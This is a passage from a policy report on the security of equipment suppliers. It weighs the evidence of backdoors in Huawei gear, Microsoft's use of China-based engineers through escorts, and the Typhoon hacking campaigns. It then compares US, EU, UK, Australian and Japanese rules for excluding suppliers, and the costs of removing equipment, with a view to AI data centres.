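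Bloomberg and the mobile operator Vodafone agree on most of the facts about flaws in Huawei equipment but disagree about whether they were backdoors. In April 2019 Vodafone acknowledged to Bloomberg that it had found vulnerabilities years earlier in Huawei equipment for its Italian business, according to TechCentral's *Vodafone is said to have found hidden ‘backdoors’ in Huawei gear* (2019). Bloomberg called them backdoors that could have given Huawei access to the fixed-line network in Italy. Vodafone replied that the "backdoor" was Telnet, an old protocol that technicians use to log in to a device and diagnose faults, and that nobody could have reached it from the internet, Fierce Network reported. Vodafone's own testing had found the flaws, and Huawei had fixed them. Vodafone had no evidence of unauthorised access, and Huawei said the whole industry used such functions, according to Reuters'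 *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*.

This was a backdoor if the word covers every login that the owner has not agreed to. New America reserves the word for access that someone left open on purpose, and nobody has shown that Huawei did that. British inspectors later found many more flaws in Huawei's code, which careless engineering explains at least as well as a plot. Vodafone's account deserves some weight because the company ran the tests, but it was also a large Huawei customer and had no wish to alarm its subscribers.

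### Access without proof of abuse

For nearly a decade, engineers in China helped Microsoft maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, revealed this in July 2025. The systems held information in the most sensitive categories below "classified", including material that directly supports military operations. The department required people who handled such data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft's workforce was global, so it hired Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, as intermediaries between its engineers and the systems.

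An engineer in China would take on a maintenance request and meet an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall or fixing a bug, and the escort then copied the engineer's commands into the government's cloud. One contractor advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were preferred. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges a month with staff in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," an escort told ProPublica.

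Microsoft responded that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that a separate internal review checked requests. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, called the remaining risk minimal because logs recorded what people did. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon's IT agency also defended the practice at first, saying the foreign experts only advised authorised administrators. These answers do not address the escort's objection. If an escort enters an engineer's commands without checking them, the engineer has most of the power he would have if he typed them himself. Logs help only if someone with the right skills reads them, and the arrangement existed because Microsoft did not want to pay enough Americans with those skills.

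Microsoft confirmed this access, so it is much better established than anything in the Bloomberg stories. But ProPublica found no proof that any of the engineers had attacked the government, and noted how hard it would be to know.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems that July. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about", ProPublica reported. New department rules in September barred staff from adversary countries, required escorts to understand the technology they supervise, and made cloud companies log each command along with the escort's identity and the engineer's country of origin, according to ProPublica. A December 2025 law banned people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from accessing the Pentagon's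 cloud directly or indirectly. That month, the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's question about the progress of the audit and investigation.

Engineers from other foreign countries may still work on these systems under escort. The Defense Department had also failed to notice the arrangement, partly because the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China, ProPublica found. Microsoft had used a similar arrangement for other federal customers, including parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Being an American company had made Microsoft eligible for this work, but it used workers whom the government's own rules excluded.

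The evidence on Chinese power inverters is thinner. Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American experts had taken apart some Chinese inverters and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. They had also found undocumented cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall between an electricity company's inverters and the internet, then switch off many inverters at once.

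The sources named no manufacturers and gave no numbers, and nobody has published a technical report that others could check. China's embassy in Washington accused critics of stretching the idea of national security to smear Chinese products. The radios could also have an innocent explanation, since manufacturers want to monitor and update inverters remotely and may use one circuit board for several models, so that some customers get a radio they never ordered. The risk of remote control is better supported. In the same article, Reuters reported that someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Customers can therefore lose the use of equipment they paid for even when no spy agency is involved.

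### Break-ins through trusted suppliers' equipment

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are Western names for two Chinese state hacking campaigns. In Volt Typhoon, hackers entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported in a February 2024 advisory that the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years. Salt Typhoon was mainly about spying. Its hackers broke into large American telecoms companies, stole call records, and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

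Neither campaign needed a Chinese supplier. The Volt Typhoon hackers exploited flaws in network devices from American companies such as Fortinet, Cisco and Netgear. They hid their activity by sending traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers, most of them old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The Salt Typhoon hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws, according to a 2025 joint advisory by American and allied agencies, which had not seen them use previously unknown ones. Weak security settings also helped them. A White House official said in December 2024 that the hackers had taken over one administrator account that controlled more than 100,000 routers.

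The American government has focused instead on where the routers were made. When it put foreign-made routers on the Covered List in March 2026, the FCC (2026) quoted a finding by security agencies that "routers produced abroad were directly implicated" in these attacks and in a third campaign, Flax Typhoon. This is true, but it is weak evidence that the place of manufacture mattered. Most routers in American homes and businesses come from abroad, as the same finding acknowledges, so hackers who attack American routers will mostly hit foreign-made ones. The agencies would need evidence that routers made in the United States resist such attacks better, or that someone had tampered with the foreign ones at the factory. In the cases described here, updating routers promptly, retiring old devices and controlling administrator accounts more tightly would have helped more than changing suppliers.

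Trusted cloud and software companies have let attackers in as well. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for senior American officials and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. ProPublica reports that a federal review board blamed security lapses at Microsoft. Three years earlier, Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. That attack showed that spies can compromise a supplier and use its signed updates against its customers.

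These confirmed cases may not be representative. A hacker who exploits a known flaw leaves traces that investigators recognize, and the victim can publish them without exposing an informant. An operation run with a supplier's cooperation is harder to detect and to discuss publicly, so the public record will understate how common such operations are. Still, the Typhoon campaigns show that China's hackers could reach some of the most valuable networks in the United States by easier means. This makes it less likely that they would risk a large company's reputation on a planted backdoor, at least for ordinary spying.

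### How much missing proof counts for

Nobody has publicly proved that Huawei's equipment contains a Chinese state backdoor, as the company's defenders often point out. How much this counts in Huawei's favor depends on how likely proof would be to surface if a backdoor existed. To illustrate with invented figures, someone might start out thinking it equally likely that a supplier has or has not planted a backdoor. If a planted backdoor had a 10% chance of becoming public within a decade, ten years without a public case should lower that person's estimate only from 50% to about 47%. If the chance of exposure were 60%, the estimate should fall to about 29%.

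That chance is probably low for a carefully targeted operation. Inspection cannot prove that a product is clean, and victims often keep quiet. The African Union said nothing publicly for a year, and then its leader denied the story. Intelligence agencies may also prefer to watch a backdoor, or to use it themselves as the Swiss did with Crypto AG. A government that knows of a backdoor may not want to reveal how it found out.

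A crude backdoor in equipment sold worldwide is much more likely to be exposed. Hostile governments and independent researchers have scrutinized Huawei's products for years, and the US government spent much of that time trying to persuade its allies to drop the company. A backdoor that others could verify would have been its best argument, but it never published one. That is decent evidence against widespread backdoors, but almost none against a few hidden in equipment for selected customers.

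None of these cases took place in an AI data centre, and there is no well-documented public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights through a supplier. The closest parallels are Microsoft's escorts, because AI companies also depend on cloud administrators, and the disputed reports about Supermicro, which now builds many AI servers. Large AI clusters have existed for only a few years, so there has been little time for a case to come to light. Theft of weights would also be easy to miss, because the owner would still have the original and might suspect nothing until a rival's model began to behave very much like its own.

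## How do allied governments decide whom to exclude?

Public proof that a supplier has spied for its government is rare, so allied laws seldom require it. Most of them instead name specific companies, cover every company owned or controlled from a certain country, or cover goods made in a certain place, regardless of who owns the factory.

Each test has gaps, as the Chinese transceiver makers with factories in Thailand and Malaysia showed. The laws also bind different people.

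| Instrument | Main test | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 (US) | Named companies | Federal agencies and their contractors |
| 1260H list (US) | Named companies with Chinese military links | The Pentagon |
| Commerce Department's supply chain powers (US) | Country of ownership, control or jurisdiction | Anyone doing business in the United States |
| Covered List (US) | Named companies and, since December 2025, place of production | Anyone selling new models in the United States |
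| CSA2, as proposed (EU) | Country of establishment or control | Operators in 18 critical sectors |
| Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 (UK) | Named companies | Public telecoms operators |

### American lists of named companies

Section 889 of the defence law that Congress passed in 2018 names Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of radios and surveillance cameras, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2019 it has barred federal agencies from buying systems in which these companies' equipment is a substantial or essential component. A second part, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses such equipment, even in offices that do no government work. A software firm that wants to sell to the Treasury therefore has to check its own phone system and security cameras.

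Section 889 names specific companies, but the Defense Secretary can extend it to any company he reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or is connected to. It also exempts telecoms equipment that cannot redirect users' traffic or see what is in it, so Congress took some account of how much access a device gives its maker.

Section 1260H of the US defence law for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, known as the 1260H list. A company qualifies if the Chinese army owns or controls it, or if it contributes to military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of making civilian industry serve the armed forces. The second category is broad, and a company can fall into it by receiving research support from the Chinese government or having a site in a particular kind of industrial zone. The January 2025 list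 named 134 companies, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

At first, being put on the 1260H list had little effect beyond frightening investors. A later law has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026. From June 2027 the Pentagon also may not buy their products through intermediaries, although components inside other companies' products are exempt. A private American cloud company can still buy from listed suppliers unless another rule prevents it.

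### Commerce's power over whole countries

The Commerce Department has a much wider power, which President Trump created by executive order in May 2019. It can block or set conditions on deals in information and communications technology if a "foreign adversary" owns or controls the supplier, or if the supplier falls under that country's jurisdiction. The list of adversaries includes China and Russia. The jurisdiction test covers even an American company's subsidiary in Shanghai. Commerce must also find that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk, so Chinese ownership alone is not enough for it to act.

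Commerce has used the power against a single company and against a whole class of goods. In June 2024 it banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. In January 2025 it issued a rule against cars that contain certain connectivity hardware or software from suppliers linked to China or Russia. The rule doesn't list specific companies, so a carmaker has to find out who owns its suppliers, and often who owns its suppliers' suppliers.

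### How an entry reaches the Covered List

The FCC publishes the Covered List, but other parts of the government decide what goes on it. Under a 2020 law, the FCC can add an entry only if one of them has made a specific finding, and it must add the entry once that finding exists. The finding can come from a national security agency, a group of executive agencies with security expertise, the Commerce Department under its supply chain powers, or Congress through Section 889.

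The dates on the list show that a restriction under one American instrument can lead to a restriction under another. The five companies named in Section 889 became the first entries in March 2021. Commerce's ban on Kaspersky software led to an entry in July 2024, about a month after the ban.

A listing affects private buyers too. Most electronic devices need an FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States, and listed equipment cannot get one. The listing does not by itself require owners to remove equipment they already have, and models with an older authorisation can stay on sale unless the FCC makes a separate rule against them.

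### Routers and the move to place of production

The March 2026 entry covers "Routers produced in a foreign country" unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security has approved them. The security finding behind it, which the FCC attached to its notice, applies "regardless of the nationality of the producer". The finding defines production as any major stage of making the device, including design and development. The entry therefore covers an American brand that designs its routers in California and assembles them in Vietnam, as well as one that designs them in Taiwan and assembles them in Texas.

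The entry is narrower than its wording suggests, because the finding defines routers as consumer-grade devices, mainly for homes, that customers can install themselves. It does not cover the large routers and switches in an AI data centre. The entry matters for AI because officials could apply the same method to other equipment, as the draft ban on Chinese transceivers suggested.

Security agencies gave two reasons for the entry: the risk of cyberattack and dependence on foreign factories. The evidence that place of production affects the risk of cyberattack is weak. On dependence, the finding cites the president's National Security Strategy, under which the United States must never rely on an outside power for core components. That reasoning concerns where factories should be, so it applies to routers from Japan as well as China, even if they are perfectly secure.

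The terms for an exemption, called a conditional approval, confirm this. An applicant has to disclose:

- every owner with a stake of 5% or more, the nationality of its directors and any foreign government influence;
- every component in the router and its country of origin, and who is responsible for software updates;
- why it does not already make the router in the United States;
- a dated plan for moving production there, with planned investment and quarterly progress reports.

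A conditional approval lasts up to 18 months. A company that satisfies the government about its ownership and firmware still has to show progress on an American factory, so the approval partly serves to give it time to move production. When the FCC published the entry, only four suppliers held conditional approvals, all for drones or drone equipment.

The place-of-production test has not entirely replaced the study of individual companies. The government bans everyone first and then examines the ownership of those who apply, so the supplier has to gather the evidence instead of the government. The test is also quick to apply. The FCC received the security finding on 20 March and published the entry on 23 March.

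### Europe's voluntary toolbox

The EU's 5G toolbox is not binding, so a government that ignores it faces no penalty. By June 2023, when the European Commission named Huawei and ZTE as high-risk suppliers, only ten of the 27 member states had used legal powers to restrict such suppliers. In 2024, Germany reached an agreement with its operators to remove Chinese equipment from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and Chinese management software from the rest by the end of 2029. The operators could keep their Chinese antennas.

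The Commission issued a broader recommendation against Huawei and ZTE in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear* (2026), but this isn't binding either. The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 (CSA2) would replace advice with law. Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, call it the natural next step after the toolbox. The European Parliament's official summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, describes the result as "mandatory derisking" of mobile networks.

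### The five steps of CSA2

CSA2 would apply to operators in 18 sectors that EU cybersecurity law already treats as critical, including energy, transport, cloud services and data centres. The European Commission proposed the following procedure in January 2026:

1. **Risk assessment.** The Commission or at least three member states ask a group of national cybersecurity authorities to assess a supply chain. The group has six months to identify threats, weak points and possible remedies.
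2. **Country designation.** The Commission decides whether a country outside the EU poses "serious and structural" non-technical risks.
3. **Key assets.** The Commission identifies the equipment that matters most in a sector. It considers whether the equipment has a sensitive function, whether an incident could cause serious disruption or leak data, and whether operators depend on a few suppliers.
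4. **Restriction.** The Commission bans operators from using high-risk suppliers' components in those assets, or imposes milder measures.
5. **Supplier list.** During the transition period that follows a ban, the Commission publishes the names of the suppliers it covers.

The second step largely determines who is excluded. The Commission would apply the draft's criteria on early reporting of software flaws, legal remedies and state-backed hackers. China has had a rule on early reporting since September 2021. The draft does not name or exempt any country, including the United States.

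Once the Commission has designated a country, every company based there or controlled from there counts as a high-risk supplier. To draw up the list of these suppliers, the Commission looks only at where a company is established and who owns and controls it. A supplier can comment on the findings about its ownership, but if it fails to answer questions in time, the Commission may assume it belongs on the list. Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT Supply Chain* (2026) criticises this process because nobody has to show that the supplier itself poses a cybersecurity risk. The consultancy suggests requiring concrete evidence, for example that a company sends sensitive data abroad or helps its government prepare cyber operations.

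That would be a high bar, and almost none of the publicly known cases about Chinese suppliers would clear it.

A company from a designated country can apply for an exemption. It must show "with clear evidence" that it has ruled out any undue interference by its government, and the Commission has nine months to decide. The Commission can attach conditions, such as regular outside audits, and can refuse if an exemption would harm the EU's interests. Huawei could hardly meet that standard. The exemption would be more useful to a company owned by investors from a designated country but with its headquarters, engineers and update servers in Europe.

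Besides losing sales, high-risk suppliers would be barred from holding European cybersecurity certificates, helping write European cybersecurity standards, or bidding for public contracts that involve components for key assets.

The milder measures in the fourth step matter for AI data centres because they would let an untrusted product stay in use under controls. The Commission could require operators to disable remote access, separate parts of a network, test hardware and software, employ only vetted staff, or buy from more than one supplier. It could also ban data transfers to countries outside the EU. Before choosing between these measures and a ban on the product, it would have to consider the economic effects and whether other suppliers exist.

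Telecoms networks would face a shorter procedure because an annex to the draft already lists their key assets, and the draft itself would ban high-risk suppliers from them. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from publication of the supplier list to remove the components, while the Commission would set deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later. For a data centre, the Commission would first have to complete the assessment and identify the key assets. Freshfields' *Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (2026) notes that the draft mentions cloud computing and semiconductors among its areas of concern. The law firm also warns that a banned component could be several tiers down the supply chain, inside a trusted company's product.

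### Emergency bans and fines

The draft law is built around designating countries, but in exceptional cases it lets the Commission act faster against a single supplier. If the Commission has sufficient reason to think that a foreign supplier's components pose a significant non-technical risk to at least three member states, it can ban them without designating a country or identifying key assets. It must first consult the member states and operators concerned and give the supplier a hearing. The ban also covers companies that the supplier controls.

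The operators that use the equipment would pay the fines. A mobile operator or data-centre company that broke a ban could be fined up to 7% of its group's worldwide annual turnover. The limit would be 2% for ignoring most of the milder measures and 1% for failing to tell the authorities who its suppliers are. National authorities would impose the fines, and member states could keep stricter rules of their own.

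The Commission would make most of its decisions under CSA2 through implementing acts, which it adopts after a committee of national officials votes. A large enough majority against an act blocks it, but if there is no clear majority either way, the Commission can often go ahead. Many governments consider this too little control over a decision that could start a trade dispute with China.

### How member states came to drop country designation

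The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but the Commission based the proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 (CSA2) on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether that basis is adequate, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report of 22 May, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Several also formally reserved their position on how the law would identify high-risk suppliers. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 advances amid member states concerns over EU competence* (2026) connects the dispute to a case involving the Estonian mobile operator Elisa, on which the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled in July.

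Germany and Spain led the opposition to an EU-wide ban on Huawei and ZTE. The Next Web reports that both wanted to keep such decisions national, warned of Chinese retaliation and argued that a ban would make Europe's new AI infrastructure more expensive. The Dutch government wrote to its parliament in June that designating whole countries could have far-reaching economic, legal and geopolitical consequences and that the criteria were not clear enough, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in reporting European doubts, but there is other evidence of such doubts. In a document seen by Tar (2026) and reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*, governments ask for a greater role in decisions on suppliers, countries and emergency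 measures.

China had given them reason to worry. The day after the proposal, its foreign ministry warned that Beijing would take necessary measures to protect Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). In June China objected at the World Trade Organization and asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions on countries and high-risk suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026).

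In late November 2026, EU member states dropped a plan to designate countries because they feared Chinese trade retaliation, according to Politico reporting summarised in Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Under the new approach, officials would assess individual companies and could still ban their equipment or order its removal. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) explains that officials would consider the risks from foreign countries within assessments of each sector, without singling out a country. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called it problematic and suggested that the EU would lose influence if it did not name its adversaries.

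Huawei probably gains little from this change, since the Commission has already named it a high-risk supplier. Lesser-known Chinese companies benefit most, because the original draft would have covered them automatically, whereas officials would now have to identify and assess each one.

The governments also want to soften the deadline for mobile networks. Under a proposal seen by Reuters and summarised in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, the deadline could depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

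None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has an equal say with the Council and could insist on country designation. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member from the Greens group, leads Parliament's work on the proposal. In September, the law firm Freshfields expected that work to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and negotiations with the Council to start in early 2027 at the earliest.

### Britain, Australia and Japan

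In Britain, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister designate an individual supplier if national security requires it, and then direct telecoms operators to limit or stop using its products. The minister may consider the quality and security of the products, how reliable the supply is, who owns the company, and how easily a foreign state could influence it. The directions must be proportionate, and an operator that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of its turnover.

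A supplier can become unacceptable because of what a third country does to it. British officials had known about Huawei's ownership and the laws of its home country for years and had thought they could manage the risk. They changed their advice after American sanctions cut the company off from its usual chips, because they could no longer be confident in the security of the replacements. In July 2020 the British government announced that Huawei would be removed from 5G networks, and in October 2022 it gave the removal legal force by designating Huawei and sending directions to 35 operators.

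The 2021 Act covers public telecoms networks and services, so a minister cannot use it to remove a supplier from an ordinary AI data centre. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 partly to bring data centres under security regulation and to let ministers give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds.

In August 2018, Australia's government told 5G operators that they might fail in their legal duty to protect their networks if they used suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". It named no company or country, so operators have to apply the description themselves. Huawei and ZTE understood that it meant them. The government has been more direct about its own systems, ordering departments in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices.

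Japan examines purchases one at a time. Under a 2022 economic security law, designated operators in sectors such as electricity, telecoms and finance must notify the government before they install critical equipment or hire outside firms to maintain it. They report who owns the supplier, the nationality of its directors and how much of its revenue comes from foreign governments. The responsible ministry normally has 30 days to respond and can recommend changes, then order them if the operator refuses. Because each review covers one supplier in one use, Japan can accept a company's equipment in a billing system and reject it in a control room. A supplier may therefore not know in advance whether it can sell.

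### One server maker under three systems

Suppose a company called Larkfield builds AI servers. Its head office is in Singapore, a private Chinese investment firm owns 60% of it, and it assembles its machines in Malaysia. Nobody has found a backdoor in them.

In the United States, Section 889 does not name Larkfield, so federal agencies can buy its servers unless the servers depend on parts from one of the named companies. The Defense Secretary could extend the ban to Larkfield if he reasonably believed that the company was connected to the Chinese government. The Pentagon could also put Larkfield on the 1260H list if it found links to military-civil fusion, but that would not stop a private cloud company from buying the servers. The Commerce Department would have the broadest power, because Larkfield's Chinese owner brings the company within the department's reach, but it would still have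 to find that the sales posed an undue or unacceptable risk.

Larkfield is also absent from the Covered List, and the list's place-of-production entries of December 2025 and March 2026 cover drones and consumer routers, not servers. The FCC's September 2026 rule on components could still block a new model if its boards contained logic-bearing parts from a listed company. If the government listed all foreign-made servers, the listing would cover Larkfield's Malaysian-made machines and those that its American competitors assemble nearby.

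No common EU rule bars Larkfield today, and each member state decides for itself. Under the Commission's January draft, designating China would have automatically made Larkfield a high-risk supplier, because a Chinese firm controls it. Cloud companies would have had to stop using Larkfield's servers once the Commission had identified servers as key assets and banned high-risk suppliers from them. Under the governments' reported revision, officials would first have to make a case against Larkfield itself.

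Britain could already designate Larkfield based on its ownership if a minister judged that national security required it. The direction would cover servers that run a mobile operator's core network, but the government would need other powers to cover identical servers in a data centre that trains AI models.

If the Chinese owner sold its stake to a Dutch pension fund, Larkfield would no longer be a high-risk supplier under the January draft, and Commerce would probably lose its main grounds for restricting it, even though the servers and the engineers who write their firmware would be the same. If Larkfield instead kept its Chinese owner but moved all its design and assembly to Texas, it would pass a place-of-production test like the one for routers, but the owner would keep whatever influence it had before.

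### Country-wide rules or findings about each company

The best argument for a country-wide rule is that the reason for distrust can apply to every company in the country. If the danger is that Chinese courts will not protect a company that refuses an order, every company under their jurisdiction poses it, and investigating each one would produce the same finding. Lists of names also go out of date, because companies set up subsidiaries, change their names and sell their parts under other brands. The FCC warns that its list of the affiliates of listed companies is incomplete.

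A rule that excludes suppliers by country is quick to apply once it exists, but adopting one can be slow. The American government added foreign routers to its exclusions in three days because the executive branch could decide alone. In the EU, 27 governments with different trade interests had to agree, and they gave up within a year. Naming a country is also a single, visible act that the country can respond to.

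The need for uniform rules is a weaker argument for designating countries than its supporters suggest. The toolbox produced a patchwork because each government made its own decision, and a single EU list of named companies would also fix that. The case for common rules concerns who should decide, and it doesn't settle whether they should designate countries or companies.

Company-by-company findings are fairer than country rules because they give the supplier something specific to contest. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi challenged its place on the predecessor of the 1260H list. A federal judge found the Pentagon's evidence too weak and blocked the restrictions, and the Pentagon then removed the company from the list. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025. Under a country rule, both companies could have contested little beyond where they were based and who owned them. DIGITALEUROPE,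 the European technology industry association, asks for an evidence-based process with clear criteria and thresholds in its position paper *Fixing certification supply chains and critical entities* (2026). The request is reasonable, although the association's members include companies that sell or use the equipment in question.

Whether a government can exclude a supplier depends largely on what it has to prove. If it must prove past spying, it will rarely be able to act, and some of its proof will be secret. If it must show only that a company is exposed to state pressure and that its product gives dangerous access, it can usually gather the facts from ownership records and engineering documents. The British and Japanese laws allow this kind of finding. This test distinguishes Larkfield's server, which has a powerful management controller, from a Chinese-made cooling fan. A rule based on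 ownership alone might treat the two the same way.

That approach seems better than a country-wide ban for the largest suppliers, because there are few of them, they have lawyers who will test the evidence, and a mistake would cost their customers a great deal. It works less well for the thousands of small companies that make chips and modules for other firms' products, since no agency has the staff to study them all. For those, a government could reasonably presume a risk based on which country controls a company and let the company rebut it, provided the company could realistically meet the standard of proof. The Commission's exemption would have needed a more realistic standard to work this way.

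Place of production is the poorest guide to the risk of spying, because the people who write the firmware and sign the updates can work anywhere. It is a better guide to the risk that a foreign government will stop shipments, since a domestic factory is harder to cut off, but a factory that imports its chips and lasers is still exposed to that risk.

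## What does exclusion cost, and does it make networks safer?

Phone networks offer the best evidence of what it costs to replace an excluded supplier's equipment, because several countries have spent years removing Huawei and ZTE from theirs. A ban on new Chinese optical transceivers would affect AI data centres in a similar way, and American cloud companies depend on Chinese suppliers far more than American phone companies ever did.

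### America's rural carriers

The largest American phone companies had mostly avoided Huawei. Its American customers were mainly small rural carriers, which had chosen its equipment because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress agreed to pay them to replace it. At first only providers with 2 million or fewer customers could claim, and Congress set aside $1.895 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

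In 2020, carriers told the FCC that removing Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $1.8 billion. Two years later, they applied for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC approved nearly $5 billion. Part of the increase came from Congress opening the reimbursement programme to larger companies in the meantime. Carriers also had little reason to keep their estimates low once the government had promised to pay.

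For more than two years the FCC could cover only about 40% of most approved costs, and many carriers put off the work. In December 2024 Congress let the agency borrow up to $3.08 billion to close the gap (Benton Institute, *FCC Anounces Additional Congressional Funding for the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks*). The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with money from a spectrum auction that raised $3.572 billion (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*, 2026). The public still paid, because the Treasury could otherwise have kept the auction money.

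Progress sped up after the full funding arrived. By June 2026 carriers had finished the work in 53 of the 126 projects, up from 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC told Congress that only 12 had also completed the final paperwork. Most of the others received extensions after showing the delay was not their fault. Six years after Congress passed the law, more than half of the projects were unfinished, even though the networks serve a small fraction of Americans.

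### Britain's forecasts

British operators had to pay for the removal themselves, and BT expected to spend about £500 million. When the government ordered the removal in July 2020, ministers predicted that it would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion, including the effect of earlier restrictions. In a 2019 study for the operators' trade body, the consultancy Assembly Research had estimated the loss to the British economy at up to £6.8 billion.

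Ministers wanted the policy to look affordable, and operators were trying to stop it. BT's figure is probably the most reliable of the three as an estimate of the company's own costs, because BT gave it to investors, who would object if the costs turned out to be higher.

The work took longer than planned. In October 2022 the government gave operators 11 more months, until the end of 2023, to remove Huawei from the core of their networks. BT missed that deadline too, although it said it had moved nearly all of its core traffic by then. Operators have until the end of 2027 to remove the rest of Huawei's 5G equipment.

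The predicted delay to 5G is harder to detect. By 2024, 5G from at least one operator was available outside roughly nine in ten British homes and offices, according to the regulator Ofcom. Coverage might have grown faster with Huawei, but operators also blamed planning rules and weak profits for the slow rollout. There will be no exact figure for the total cost of removing Huawei's equipment, because operators combined much of the work with upgrades they were making anyway.

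### Rival estimates for Europe

Europe has more Chinese equipment to remove, and four organisations have estimated what the Commission's draft law, CSA2, would cost. One is the Commission, which wants the law to pass. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, published *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026). Seven operators that use Chinese equipment, or compete with companies that do, funded the study. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which speaks for Chinese companies, published an estimate with the accounting firm KPMG. The Danish firm Strand Consult, which has argued against Chinese suppliers for almost nine years, answered the operators in its *Fact-Check*.

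| Who made the estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years | Mobile networks in the EU |
| GSMA Intelligence | €30–40 billion | Mobile, fixed and long-distance networks in the EU |
| China Chamber of Commerce and KPMG | €57.4 billion over five years | All losses to telecoms operators and related businesses |
| Strand Consult | €2.5 billion | 5G radio equipment in Germany |

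The headline of TechRadar's *EU's Huawei purge could cost taxpayers a staggering €40 billion* puts the operators' figure at four times what Brussels had admitted. CybersecAsia points out that much of that gap comes from what each side counted. For mobile networks alone, GSMA Intelligence estimates €16–22 billion, which is still about 60% to 70% more than the Commission's total of roughly €10–13 billion, but a difference of that size is an ordinary disagreement about costs.

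GSMA Intelligence asked the seven operators, which serve nearly half of the EU's mobile connections, to estimate their own costs, then used their average cost per connection to estimate costs for other operators. The higher total applies this average to all other operators. That probably overstates the cost, since 71% of the surveyed operators had launched a network with Chinese equipment in the past ten years, compared with 51% of the others. The lower total leaves out operators with no record of such a launch, but still applies the full average to any operator that has one, however little Chinese equipment it uses. Both totals also leave out some costs, such as disruption to customers and the book value of scrapped equipment.

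A larger problem is that the study counts the full price of buying and installing new equipment, even though operators would have had to replace the old equipment eventually. Suppose a set of antennas costs €100 million and lasts ten years. If a ban forces the operator to replace it after eight years, the operator loses two years of use, worth about €20 million. If the operator has to replace it after two years, the loss is about €80 million. The cost of exclusion therefore depends heavily on how new the equipment is and how long operators have to remove it. This is the best reason for the flexible deadlines that EU governments now want.

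Strand Consult also says that operators can replace Chinese equipment during normal upgrades. It counts about 100 5G networks in the EU, of which some 70 have no Chinese radio equipment or will have none by the time the draft law would take effect. The other 30 or so operators would bear nearly all the cost. For Germany, it multiplies about 46,000 Huawei sites by €50,000 each and gets €2.5 billion, though its rounded numbers come to €2.3 billion. It calls this a modest one-off expense. But Deutsche Telekom's share would be €1.1 billion, and Strand Consult estimates that the company spends only about €300 million a year on radio equipment in Germany. The company would struggle to fit nearly four years of spending into the 36 months that the draft law allows.

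Strand Consult also blames these operators for ignoring a clear warning, since they installed most of the equipment after member states had agreed on the 5G toolbox. The warning was less clear than that, because the toolbox was voluntary. Still, the operators knew the political risk when they placed their orders, and their competitors paid to avoid it.

### Would prices rise?

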